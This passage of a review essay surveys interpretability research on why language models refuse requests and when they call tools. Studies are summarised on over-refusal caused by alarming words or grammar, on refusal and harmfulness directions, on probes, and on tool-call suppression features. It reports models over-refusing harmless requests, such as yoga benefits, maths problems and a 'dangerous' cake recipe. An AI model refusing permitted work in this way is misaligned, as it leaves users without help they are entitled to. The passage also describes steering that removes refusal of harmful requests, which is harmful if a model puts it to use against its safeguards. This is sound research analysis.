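| Llama 3, level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3, level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3, level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2, trigger | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2, level 1 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 2, level 2 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama 2, level 3 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

Refusals rise sharply after training, but they fall as the paraphrases move away from the training requests. The Llama 3 results in the last column are the most informative because its refusal rate was low at every level before training. The drop from 71 to 45 per cent therefore can't simply mean that the distant paraphrases looked more innocent to begin with. For Llama 2, some of the drop was there before training.

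However, some of the rise has nothing to do with familiar content. A model that sees only refusals in training can learn to refuse nearly everything, which would account for most of the middle column. Mixing in ordinary instructions doesn't always prevent this. In another of the team's tests, the Llama 3 model was trained on refusals and a standard set of harmless instructions. It then refused 96 per cent of grade-school maths problems, up from none. Maths problems share little content with burglary or fraud, so the model must have become readier to refuse in general. Familiar content may add to that, but level 3 paraphrases are also vaguer than the triggers, and the team did not compare them with equally vague requests on unrelated topics.

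Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama 2. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations for harmless user questions and for the extracted triggers, at the last token of the prompt and from layer 15 onwards. Refused questions were closer to their nearest triggers than answered questions were, whether the team used the nearest 5, 10, 15 or 20.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The model tested had been trained only on refusals and refused about 95 per cent of the triggers. Late activations at the last token reflect the reply the model is about to give, so two prompts could have similar activations simply because the model is about to refuse both. A test could avoid this problem by measuring similarity in the model before safety training and checking whether it predicts later refusals.

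### Single alarming words

Words offer a cleaner test than topics because a researcher can change one word and leave the rest of the request alone. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search procedure for finding harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrites a prompt, adding sensitive words, suspicious-looking context or strong emotion. The procedure favours versions that Llama-3.1-8B is likely to refuse and discards any that GPT-4o judges unsafe. Human annotators rated 93 per cent of the final 582 prompts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65 per cent of them, and refusal rates in eight other models ranged from 12 per cent in Mistral 7B to 74 per cent in Claude 3.5.

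Wu and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly each input token influenced the refusal. In a request for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode" with flavour, the two quoted words had an especially strong influence. When the team changed them to "bold" and "burst", Llama-3.1-8B gave the recipe. The swap is better evidence than the gradients because it is an intervention, but the team shows it only for selected examples. The team also designed its search to add sensitive words, so their influence across the dataset is partly a result of how the dataset was built.

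Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested words on a much larger scale, in eight open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. Adding one unrelated harm word to the end of a prompt that the models had answered raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points. In Qwen3.5-4B, the effect held even for prompts where, in a separate chat, the model could identify the word that did not belong.

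The added word may change what the request appears to ask for, so this result doesn't prove that the models ignore meaning. In a related test with harmless prompts, 98.6 per cent of refusals addressed the added word as part of the request. Replacing a word with a synonym avoids most of this problem. In harmless prompts that the models refused, a single replacement lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by 2 points at most. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning, so some replacements may have softened the request.

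Zhang and colleagues also compared activations at the end of prompts containing harm words, such as "bomb", with activations for matched neutral words, such as "garden", and averaged the differences into one direction. Adding a vector in this direction raised refusal in all eight models and subtracting it lowered refusal, in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. They then appended each of 71,583 words to harmless prompts and measured how far it moved Qwen3.5-4B's activations along that direction. Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime moved them furthest towards refusal. Weapon words such as "bomb" and "gun" also ranked high but had a smaller effect.

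A word's effect in this scan depends largely on the word itself. The model's representation of the word outside any sentence predicted the effect with a correlation of 0.84. But the scan was poor at predicting what a synonym would do in a real request. The difference in score between the original word and its replacement had almost no correlation with the change in refusal (−0.05 to 0.16 across models), while the shift that the replacement caused in that particular prompt had a much stronger one (0.31 to 0.80). The rest of the sentence therefore affects how much an alarming word counts, so the models don't work from a fixed blacklist.

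The two teams also looked at where in the network a word has its effect. Wu and colleagues found that information from alarming words flowed most strongly in the first 15 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues found that late MLP layers contributed 73 per cent of the shift towards refusal, while direct attention to the word from the end of the prompt contributed only 1 per cent. These findings are compatible if early layers spread information about the word to other positions and later layers convert it into a push towards refusal, though the teams used different models and measures. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of their experiments shows that safety training created this sensitivity.

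### Length and sentence complexity

Not every aspect of form affects refusal. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language while keeping their meaning. The task is legitimate, but the models refused or added moral commentary in roughly 3 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The posts behind these over-refusals and the full datasets had largely overlapping distributions of length, number of clauses and parse-tree depth, a measure of how deeply phrases nest.

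Other properties of the posts mattered more. Posts that led to over-refusals had higher toxicity scores on average from an automatic classifier. Posts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among over-refusals as in the data overall, and posts about religion were 1.49 times as common. Swear words mattered less, and in one dataset only about a fifth of the posts that led to over-refusals contained any.

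This limits the case for grammar but doesn't contradict it. Im and colleagues gave the model the same command every time and varied only the text it had to rewrite, so they didn't test whether a command draws more refusals than a question. Their results do make it unlikely that the grammar results come just from some forms being longer or more complicated than others.

The findings on toxicity and target groups don't show that refusals depended on the meaning of the requests, either. The user wants to remove the hatred, so a model that refuses because the post is hateful is responding to the post's content rather than the purpose of the task. Refusals also varied with the language of the post. When the team translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them and translated the results back, over-refusals on one dataset fell from 11.8 to 1.1 per cent. Translation can soften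 a text, so some of that drop may reflect a change in content, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain if refusals depended only on what the user wanted the model to do.

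## The case that refusal follows harmful meaning

Grammar and alarming words can change whether a model refuses, but perhaps only for requests that are already close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. According to the meaning-based account, the model computes how harmful a request is and refuses because of the result. Supporting this account requires showing that some activations vary with harm and not only with wording, and that intervening on those activations affects refusal. The best-known early work on the refusal direction included interventions, but it didn't separate harm from refusal.

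### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At every layer and every template token after the instruction, they subtracted each model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. They kept the resulting vector with the strongest effect on refusal and the fewest side effects.

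Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

That reply doesn't establish that the direction represents danger, because a model that has begun to refuse usually gives danger as the reason. The comparison can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, describing "refusal direction" as a functional label for something that might represent "harm" or "danger".

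### More than one direction

Later work also revised the claim that there is only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimisation method instead of averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they found what they call concept cones, with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every direction r that combines several perpendicular vectors b with weights λ that are not negative:

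r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Directions throughout such a cone affect refusal, although some become less effective as the cone gains dimensions, especially in smaller models.

The team found that perpendicular directions don't always act independently. Removing one could weaken another in later layers, because those layers transform the activations non-linearly. The team therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. The team found several such directions that still affected refusal, though each further one had a weaker effect.

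These results show that a model has several partly separate ways to arrive at a refusal, but they don't show what each direction represents. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

Some of the variety seems to concern how a model declines rather than why. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of declined request, including those that were unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or missing necessary details. Each kind had a distinct direction, yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. An analysis of sparse features suggested a shared core plus features that affect the style of the reply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect when the direction for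 harmful content was added to requests for Gemma-2-9B's system prompt. The model still declined, but in the style of a refusal of harmful content.

### Harm and refusal at different token positions

To separate harm from refusal, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the template, just before the reply. Both positions can draw on the whole instruction through attention, but only the later one can also draw on the template tokens after the instruction.

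Those template tokens contribute to refusal. Without them, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama 2, from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2. Some of the drop may have occurred because an incomplete template is an unusual input. All three models still refused most of the requests.

At each layer and position, the team then computed one cluster centre by averaging the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and another by averaging those for harmless requests that it answered. They scored other requests by how much closer they lay to the harmful centre than to the harmless one. This is much as Klerings and colleagues did, except that this team scored each request at a single token. The table shows which centre the exceptional cases were closer to on average.

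| Request | End of the instruction | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the activations group mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, but at the end of the template they group mainly by whether the model will refuse. The grouping by refusal appears in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

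Grouping by refusal at the end of the template is partly expected, since the model produces the first token of its reply there. The grouping also strengthens the earlier doubt about Xue and colleagues' similarity scores, which were computed at the same position.

The result at the end of the instruction is more informative, but the choice of datasets may have contributed to it. The over-refused prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" The answered harmless group also contained XSTest prompts, so the two groups might have clustered together because they were written in a similar style. But style can't explain the whole pattern, because the same over-refused prompts move to the other cluster at the end of the template.

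The averages also hide a difference between the two kinds of error. Zhao and colleagues used the harm score, averaged over layers, to classify individual requests:

| Model | Harmless but refused: scored as harmless (%) | Harmful but answered: scored as harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 54.6 |

The evidence that models over-refuse requests they encode as harmless is therefore fairly strong. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) supports this, reporting that over-refused prompts overlapped in activation space with prompts the model did not refuse. There is weaker evidence that models answer requests they encode as harmful. More than 40 per cent of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered scored as harmless, so the models may have missed the harm.

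### The reply inversion task

Clusters show what information is present, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether it affects behaviour. They computed two directions:

harmfulness direction = harmful average − harmless average, at the end of the instruction

refusal direction = refused average − answered average, at the end of the template

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94 per cent of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. The team suggests that a harm signal is not always enough to produce a refusal.

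The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but Wollschläger and colleagues showed that nearly perpendicular vectors can still interact. Both directions also led to the same behaviour, so telling them apart required a prompt for which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words.

Their solution was the reply inversion task. They inserted each request into a prompt that told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". A vector that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", whereas one that only encourages refusing language should favour "No" whatever the request means.

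| Request and usual answer | Intervention | Expected if the vector carries harm | Expected if it carries refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, "No" | Add the vector | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmless, "No" | Subtract the vector | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Harmful, "Certainly" | Subtract the vector | "No" | "Certainly" |

The results in Qwen2 matched these predictions. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted answers towards "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests shifted them towards "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests left it at "Certainly". The team reports similar results in the other models and with other wordings of the question.

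An unchanged answer is weak evidence, because a vector with no effect would give the same result. The most informative test of the refusal direction is therefore subtracting it from harmless requests. This tended to make the model answer "Certainly". If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made "No" more likely.

The harmfulness direction leads the model to answer "Certainly" in this task but to refuse ordinary prompts, so it also can't simply be making agreeable words more likely. A change in how the model assesses the request explains both effects. This is good evidence that the assessment of harm and the tendency to refuse are separate causes of the model's output.

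However, the task doesn't separate harmful meaning from alarming wording, because a model that reacts to the word "bomb" might also label the request as potentially harmful. The team also found that in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other risk categories, while the corresponding refusal directions had an average similarity of 0.89. The lower similarity between harmfulness directions may mean that the model encodes different kinds of harm, but it could also reflect each category's distinct vocabulary.

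### Results in other models

Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof, and their three models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. *HARC* (2026) reports the same internal structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions diverged most in the late layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the finding to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16.

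The same paper's results are more mixed on whether refusal depends on harm. Refusal followed harm in two of the four models, OLMo and GPT-OSS, although the evidence for GPT-OSS was only correlational. In a third model, refusal followed moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth didn't distinguish between the two. Moral content is also part of meaning, so the third model's result fits a semantic account of refusal but doesn't support one based specifically on harm.

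One steering result also failed when compared with a random vector of equal length. The harm direction changed none of the model's answers, but pushed them towards "safe". The claim that harm and refusal are separate therefore has wider support than the claim that harm causes refusal in every model.

### Probes that learn wording

All these directions depend on examples labelled harmful or harmless, and the two sets usually differ in phrasing too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training probes on the activations of seven chat models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to detect malicious requests. Accuracy exceeded 98 per cent on held-out examples from the training datasets but fell to between 0 and 43 per cent on harmful requests from other datasets.

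In the most extreme cases, the classifiers labelled nearly every new harmful request as harmless. For Llama 3.1 70B, one classifier scored 99.4 per cent on familiar data but 0.4 per cent on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Its harmful training examples came from a set of forbidden questions and its harmless ones from a set of instructions. AdvBench consists of instructions, so the classifier had probably learned to separate questions from instructions.

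Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of requests while preserving their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers that detected harm should have labelled the new versions harmless, but these did so in only 8 to 37 per cent of cases. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, the classifiers labelled 83 to 100 per cent of them harmless. They also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts. The team concluded that the classifiers had learned instruction patterns and trigger words.

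This is strong evidence against the probes, although the replacements may exaggerate the failure. GPT-4o was instructed to use similar-looking words, with "lauder clothes" as a suggested replacement for "launder money". A model might reasonably treat that as a misspelled harmful request.

The experiment also tested classifiers that researchers had added, not the computation the model uses to refuse. A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples most easily. If phrasing is enough to separate them, the classifier can learn to rely on phrasing instead of harm, even when the activations contain both. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of harm or that refusal depends on the same shortcut. The probe that Klerings and colleagues trained on commands at least kept its modest accuracy across grammatical forms.

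Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. When they asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models were right in 96.5 to 100 per cent of cases. But this test used standard datasets, and they had found that classifiers based only on counts of words and short phrases could separate such datasets with 84 to 100 per cent accuracy, so the models might also have relied on alarming vocabulary. Asking the models about the bread request and the other rewritten prompts would have been a harder test.

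### What the steering results add

Zhao and colleagues used some of the same datasets, so their harmfulness direction could also reflect wording. They acknowledge that their detector can fail on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. But it classified most of the over-refused XSTest prompts as harmless, while the probes in *False Sense of Security* often flagged XSTest prompts. This may be partly because the harmless examples Zhao and colleagues used included alarming words. The activations therefore seem to contain information that distinguishes an alarming word from a harmful request, even if a probe trained on easier data doesn't detect it.

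Steering adds evidence that the model uses whatever the harmfulness direction contains. It also makes it unlikely that the direction represents only instruction patterns, since there is no obvious reason why adding the phrasing of a command would make the model say that a harmless request could cause harm. The direction could still represent alarming vocabulary, because a vector that imitated the presence of the word "bomb" could produce both the changed answer and the refusals. A stronger test would compute the direction from harmful and harmless requests that share the same alarming words, then repeat the reply inversion task.

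In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) controlled for form but not vocabulary. They used GPT-5.4 to replace the harmful phrases in 385 requests with harmless ones, and human reviewers checked that each pair kept the same sentence structure and length. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B to tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones. In English and 12 other languages, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

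The words that differ within each pair can explain this result, although sentence structure and length can't. The team also trained and tested the probes on parts of the same dataset, which probably use similar harmful words. It read the activations at the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that they reflect refusal more than harmfulness, so the probes may have detected that the model was about to refuse.

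### Harm compared with alarming wording

Behavioural tests avoid some of these problems because they measure refusal directly. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and alarming wording independently and found that refusal depended mainly on harm and to a lesser extent on wording.

By Klerings and colleagues' counts, Gemma-2 2B refused harmful commands 75 percentage points more often than harmless ones, whereas changing the grammar of the harmful requests lowered refusal by at most 24 points. The harmful and harmless commands covered similar topics, so topic alone can't explain the 75-point difference. However, the harmless commands probably contained fewer alarming words, so some of the difference may come from vocabulary.

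Even if harm is the main influence on refusal overall, vocabulary can still decide individual cases. Zhang and colleagues turned answers into refusals by adding a single harm-related word to the prompt.

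## The case that calling a tool is the default and the request can suppress it

When a chat model refuses a harmful request, something in the request overrides its usual tendency to comply. Gong and colleagues propose a similar account of tool use, in which the scaffold makes a call likely whenever the user sets a task, and some requests suppress the call. If they are right, a request doesn't have to supply a reason for calling the tool, such as a goal the tool serves or details that fill its parameters.

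### From a verb to a vector

In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B has a single tool, which writes a file and takes a file path and the file's content. The user names a file and asks the model to do something with a function in it. Each prompt has a "write" version, whose verb asks for action (add, build, complete, save or write), and a "discuss" version, whose verb asks for a reply in text (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). The team kept only pairs in which the model called the tool for the write version and replied in text for the discuss version. This selection guarantees a clean split between the versions, so the experiments explain how the split arises but don't measure how common it is.

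Both versions are commands that name the same file, so they have the same grammar and the user's details fit the tool's parameters equally well. Those two factors matter elsewhere, but here only the verb can account for the difference.

Patching showed that in early layers, the activation at the verb's own position carried the decision. In later layers, the verb's influence moved to the last position of the prompt, and at layer 24 of 36 the activation there decided every held-out case. At that layer and position, the team subtracted the average "discuss" activation from the average "write" activation to get its steering vector, the tool-call vector.

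Adding this vector to "discuss" prompts raised the call token's logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability) from 25.1 to 32.5, about its usual level of 32.3 on "write" prompts. Subtracting the vector from "write" prompts lowered the logit to 24.8, and the calls stopped.

The choice of layer matters more for stopping calls than for starting them. With a separate vector for each layer, adding the vector produced calls on 82 per cent of "discuss" prompts at layer 22 and on all of them from layer 23. Subtracting it left calls on 46 per cent of "write" prompts at layer 22, 12 per cent at layer 23 and none at layer 24. A random vector of equal length produced calls on 19 per cent of "discuss" prompts at layer 24 and almost none at the neighbouring layers, so disturbance alone may explain a little of the effect at layer 24.

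### Transfer beyond coding prompts

With web search, database and email tools, adding the vector always produced a call and subtracting it always prevented one, across 100 pairs for each tool. But the team kept the coding scaffold, rescaled the vector for each tool and again changed only the first verb. The tests therefore used new tools and vocabulary but the same kind of contrast.

A harder test used telecoms support conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. At its original length, the vector suppressed 36.7 per cent of tool calls when subtracted and turned 70 per cent of text turns into calls when added. A random vector changed 1.5 per cent of the calls and none of the text turns. The vector clearly influences these decisions, but most calls had enough other support to survive its subtraction.

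Gong and colleagues also wrote 600 requests without an explicit action verb, using openings such as "Is it true that" and "I haven't gotten to". They selected 160 that produced a call, and subtracting the vector stopped 93 per cent of those calls.

The team concedes that this doesn't show the model reaches its decision the same way for every request. The vector acts late in the network, where several different earlier computations could produce the same signal. Subtracting the vector could therefore block a call regardless of which computation led to it.

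### What the scaffold contributes

The vector alone can't show which behaviour is the default, because it is a difference between two averages and would be the same whether "write" promoted a call or "discuss" suppressed one. To get a baseline, the team tested neutral verbs (consider, handle, take, use and process) and removed parts of the scaffold. The table gives the average probability that the first token opens a tool call.

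| Scaffold | Neutral request | "Discuss" request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool definition, format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions, format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Role instructions, filler text, format template | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions, tool definition | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

With the format template alone, the model almost always opens a tool call, even when the user asks for a discussion and the prompt defines no tool. It almost never opens one without the template.

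Some of the template's effect may be plain copying, because the template contains the token that opens a call. Without the template, the model also has no instructions on how to write a call, so it might begin one in another form, which the first-token measure would miss. The ablation shows that the template controls the opening token, but it is weaker evidence that the template makes the model more willing to use tools.

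The tool definition makes the decision more sensitive to the request. Adding it to the role instructions and the template widened the gap between neutral and "discuss" requests from 0.54 to 0.85. Filler text of the same length widened the gap only to 0.58, so the definition's content matters, not just its length. This favours a semantic reading, since asking for a discussion should count against a call mainly when the model has information about what the tool does.

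### How strong the default is

A second comparison, on 300 tasks with the full scaffold, shows how much the answer depends on the baseline:

| Request | Cases with a tool call (%) |
|---|---|
| Empty turn, greeting or unrelated question | 0.0 |
| Task without a verb | 32.3 |
| Task with a neutral verb | 86.7 |
| Task with a "write" verb | 100.0 |
| Task with a "discuss" verb | 0.0 |

"Write" raises the tool-calling rate by 13 percentage points compared with neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process", while "discuss" lowers it by 87. That looks like a default that some requests suppress. But "write" raises the rate by 68 points compared with the task alone, and "discuss" lowers it by only 32, which looks more like promotion. Neither baseline is clearly right, because "handle" and "process" already imply action and a function definition without a verb is an incomplete request.

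The team says the tendency depends on the task, and results from other prompts support this. Liu and colleagues found almost no calls when they paired requests with random tools, although their prompts to Qwen3 also contained a format template. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B answered only 29 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, yet almost never called the search tool it had. Steering the model with a vector could raise its call rate for search, a calculator and Python, so it had a general control for calling tools, but it answered directly by default.

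Other agents, by contrast, tend to call tools too often. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes current agents as calling tools indiscriminately, even for questions they can answer themselves, and *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) attributes over-calling to a built-in offset in favour of calls. So the default seems to depend on the model, the tool and the task.

### The features that suppress a call

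Gong and colleagues measured how much each component adds along the tool-call vector at the last prompt position, to find how the model forms it. The gap along this vector between "write" and "discuss" prompts stays near zero for the first fifteen layers and grows sharply in layers 20 to 23. MLP layers contribute 78 per cent of the growth there, and attention heads contribute the rest.

The team then used transcoders to split the MLP outputs into sparse features and scored each feature's contribution to the gap:

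contribution = (activation for "write" − activation for "discuss") × (feature's output along the vector)

A feature can widen the gap by being more active on "write" requests and pushing towards a call, or by being more active on "discuss" requests and pushing against one. Over the four layers, the second kind contributed about twice as much in total as the first, and most of the difference came from layer 23. One feature of the second kind favours tokens such as "none", "neither" and "nothing", and is most active on prompts with "discuss" and "explore".

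The remaining third came from features more active on "write" requests, so suppression is most, but not all, of the mechanism. The suppressors may signal that the tool is unnecessary, but this interpretation is also tentative. The team assigned features to families using fixed rules based on the tokens the features favour and the verbs that activate them. A feature that only registers a request for discussion could pass the same rules.

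Interventions give better evidence that the features suppress calls. Removing the output of the five strongest suppressors, out of 655,360 features, raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 3 to 25.5 per cent, while removing five random suppressors from the same layers left it at 2.5 per cent. About three quarters of the prompts still produced text after the strongest five were removed.

A broader swap changed the call rate more in one direction than in the other. When the team replaced all the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 on "discuss" prompts with those from the matching "write" prompts, the call rate rose to 95 per cent. The reverse swap lowered the rate on "write" prompts only from 100 to 93 per cent. Both swaps moved the activations about three quarters of the way along the vector towards the other kind of prompt. So the model stops calling only when its activations are close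 to the "discuss" end, as one would expect if calling were the default for these coding tasks. But the reverse swap shows that the MLP outputs from "discuss" prompts are rarely enough to stop a call when the rest of the computation comes from a "write" prompt.

### How later layers turn the signal into a call

After layer 24, three scaffold-reading attention heads, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33, shift attention from the role instructions to the format template when the user asks the model to write. They also add more to the call token's logit on these requests. Adding the tool-call vector to "discuss" prompts raised their contributions almost to the "write" level. For one head in layer 33, the contribution rose from 11.1 to 24.4, compared with 24.6 on "write" prompts.

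These heads respond to the decision, but their influence on it varies. Copying the layer 29 head's output from a "write" prompt into a "discuss" prompt raised the call rate from 3.6 to 21.3 per cent. Copying the output of one layer 33 head raised it to 8.5 per cent, while copying the other's did not raise it. Two heads in layers 25 and 28 add little to the call token directly but had larger effects, raising the call rate to 40 and 36 per cent. They probably work through later components.

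An MLP feature in layer 34 responds to the boundaries of tool definitions and raises the call token's logit. Setting this feature to its "write" level on "discuss" prompts produced calls in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 6.5 per cent for a control feature.

The search for a compact circuit was less successful. A set of 18 components recovered the full difference in score between the two kinds of prompt, but random sets of the same size recovered 98 per cent of it on average. The vector therefore summarises a computation spread over many components. Liu and colleagues, who studied irrelevant tools, instead trace the decision to competing semantic and structural routes through attention.

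### The same test in seven models

The team repeated the analysis in six more models, building a separate vector for each. Patching one layer at the last position produced calls on 93.5 to 100 per cent of "discuss" prompts. Features more active on "discuss" requests contributed more than the others in every model, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. Transfer was less consistent, as these percentages of changed decisions show:

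| Model | New tools, both directions | Conversations: calls stopped | Conversations: calls started | Requests without an action verb: calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7 | 61.3 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 36.7 | 70.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.1 | 88.4 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 91.3 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
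| Granite-3.3-8B | 43.0 | 95.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 |

Granite, an IBM model, is the clearest exception. Its vector changed fewer than half the decisions with new tools and stopped only about a third of the calls on requests without an action verb. Making the vector 1.5 times as long raised the share of those calls it stopped to 88.5 per cent, against 27.5 per cent for a random vector, so its direction still mattered to some extent. Qwen3.5-4B's vector could stop calls in conversations but hardly ever start them, even though it came from telecoms conversations in the same benchmark.

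Some of the perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. In Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector 1.5 times as long as the original tool-call vector stopped 74 per cent of calls on requests without an action verb, so many of those calls were easy to disrupt. In both Qwen3.5 models, the team intervened at the input to the last layer, where a vector could work simply by making the call token more or less likely, whatever the model had computed about the request. The team reports no confidence intervals for its main causal results.

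### Whether the verb's meaning matters

Gong and colleagues conclude that the model uses the meaning of the request to regulate tool calls. Their best evidence comes from testing two verbs with each of two tools. When the tool wrote files, Qwen3-8B called it on 100 per cent of "write" requests and 4 per cent of "review" requests. When the tool submitted reviews, the model called it on 34 per cent of "write" requests and 100 per cent of "review" requests. Whether "review" suppresses calls therefore depends on what the available tool does.

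This rules out a fixed list of verbs that prevent calls. But the tools were named "write_file" and "submit_review", so the model could have matched each verb to the tool name that contained it. Word matching can't explain the whole pattern, because "add", "build", "complete" and "save" also triggered the file-writing tool without appearing in its name. A stronger test would give both tools neutral names and describe their functions without using either verb.

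The timing of the signals doesn't settle the question either. At the last prompt position, a probe could distinguish "write" from "discuss" requests by layer 1 in all seven models. A signal this early probably reflects which verb the prompt contains, since the model has done little computation that could relate the verb to the tool. The tool-call vector grows much later, by which point the model could have compared the request with the tool, but it could also have applied a learned association between certain verbs and text replies.

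Even if the model uses the verb's meaning, that is a narrower ability than checking whether a tool is relevant. "Discuss" indicates what kind of reply the user wants, but to recognize that a Switch catalogue can't answer a PlayStation question, the model must compare what the tool does with what the user wants. The team did not test whether irrelevant tools activate the same suppressors, and its analysis excludes whether the model picks an appropriate tool.

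### A default of declining to answer

Research on factual questions has found a default in the opposite direction. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They replaced its MLP layers with a transcoder and traced how the resulting features influenced one another on individual prompts. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised that it could find no record of him, but it answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan.

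In this account, features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote the apology. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group and let the model answer. As with tool calls, the surrounding format sets a default that something in the request can suppress, but here the default is to decline. Without the chat format, the same model continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

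Interventions gave the account uneven support. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question only sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical", and activating the unfamiliar-name features on that question did not make the model decline. Most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the default less cautiously than these results justify.

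Earlier work supports the role of familiarity more than the existence of a default. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) searched Gemma 2 for sparse features that separate familiar from unfamiliar players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. One feature responded to "20 Angry Men" but not to the real film "12 Angry Men". Amplifying this feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly every question about unknown entities, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

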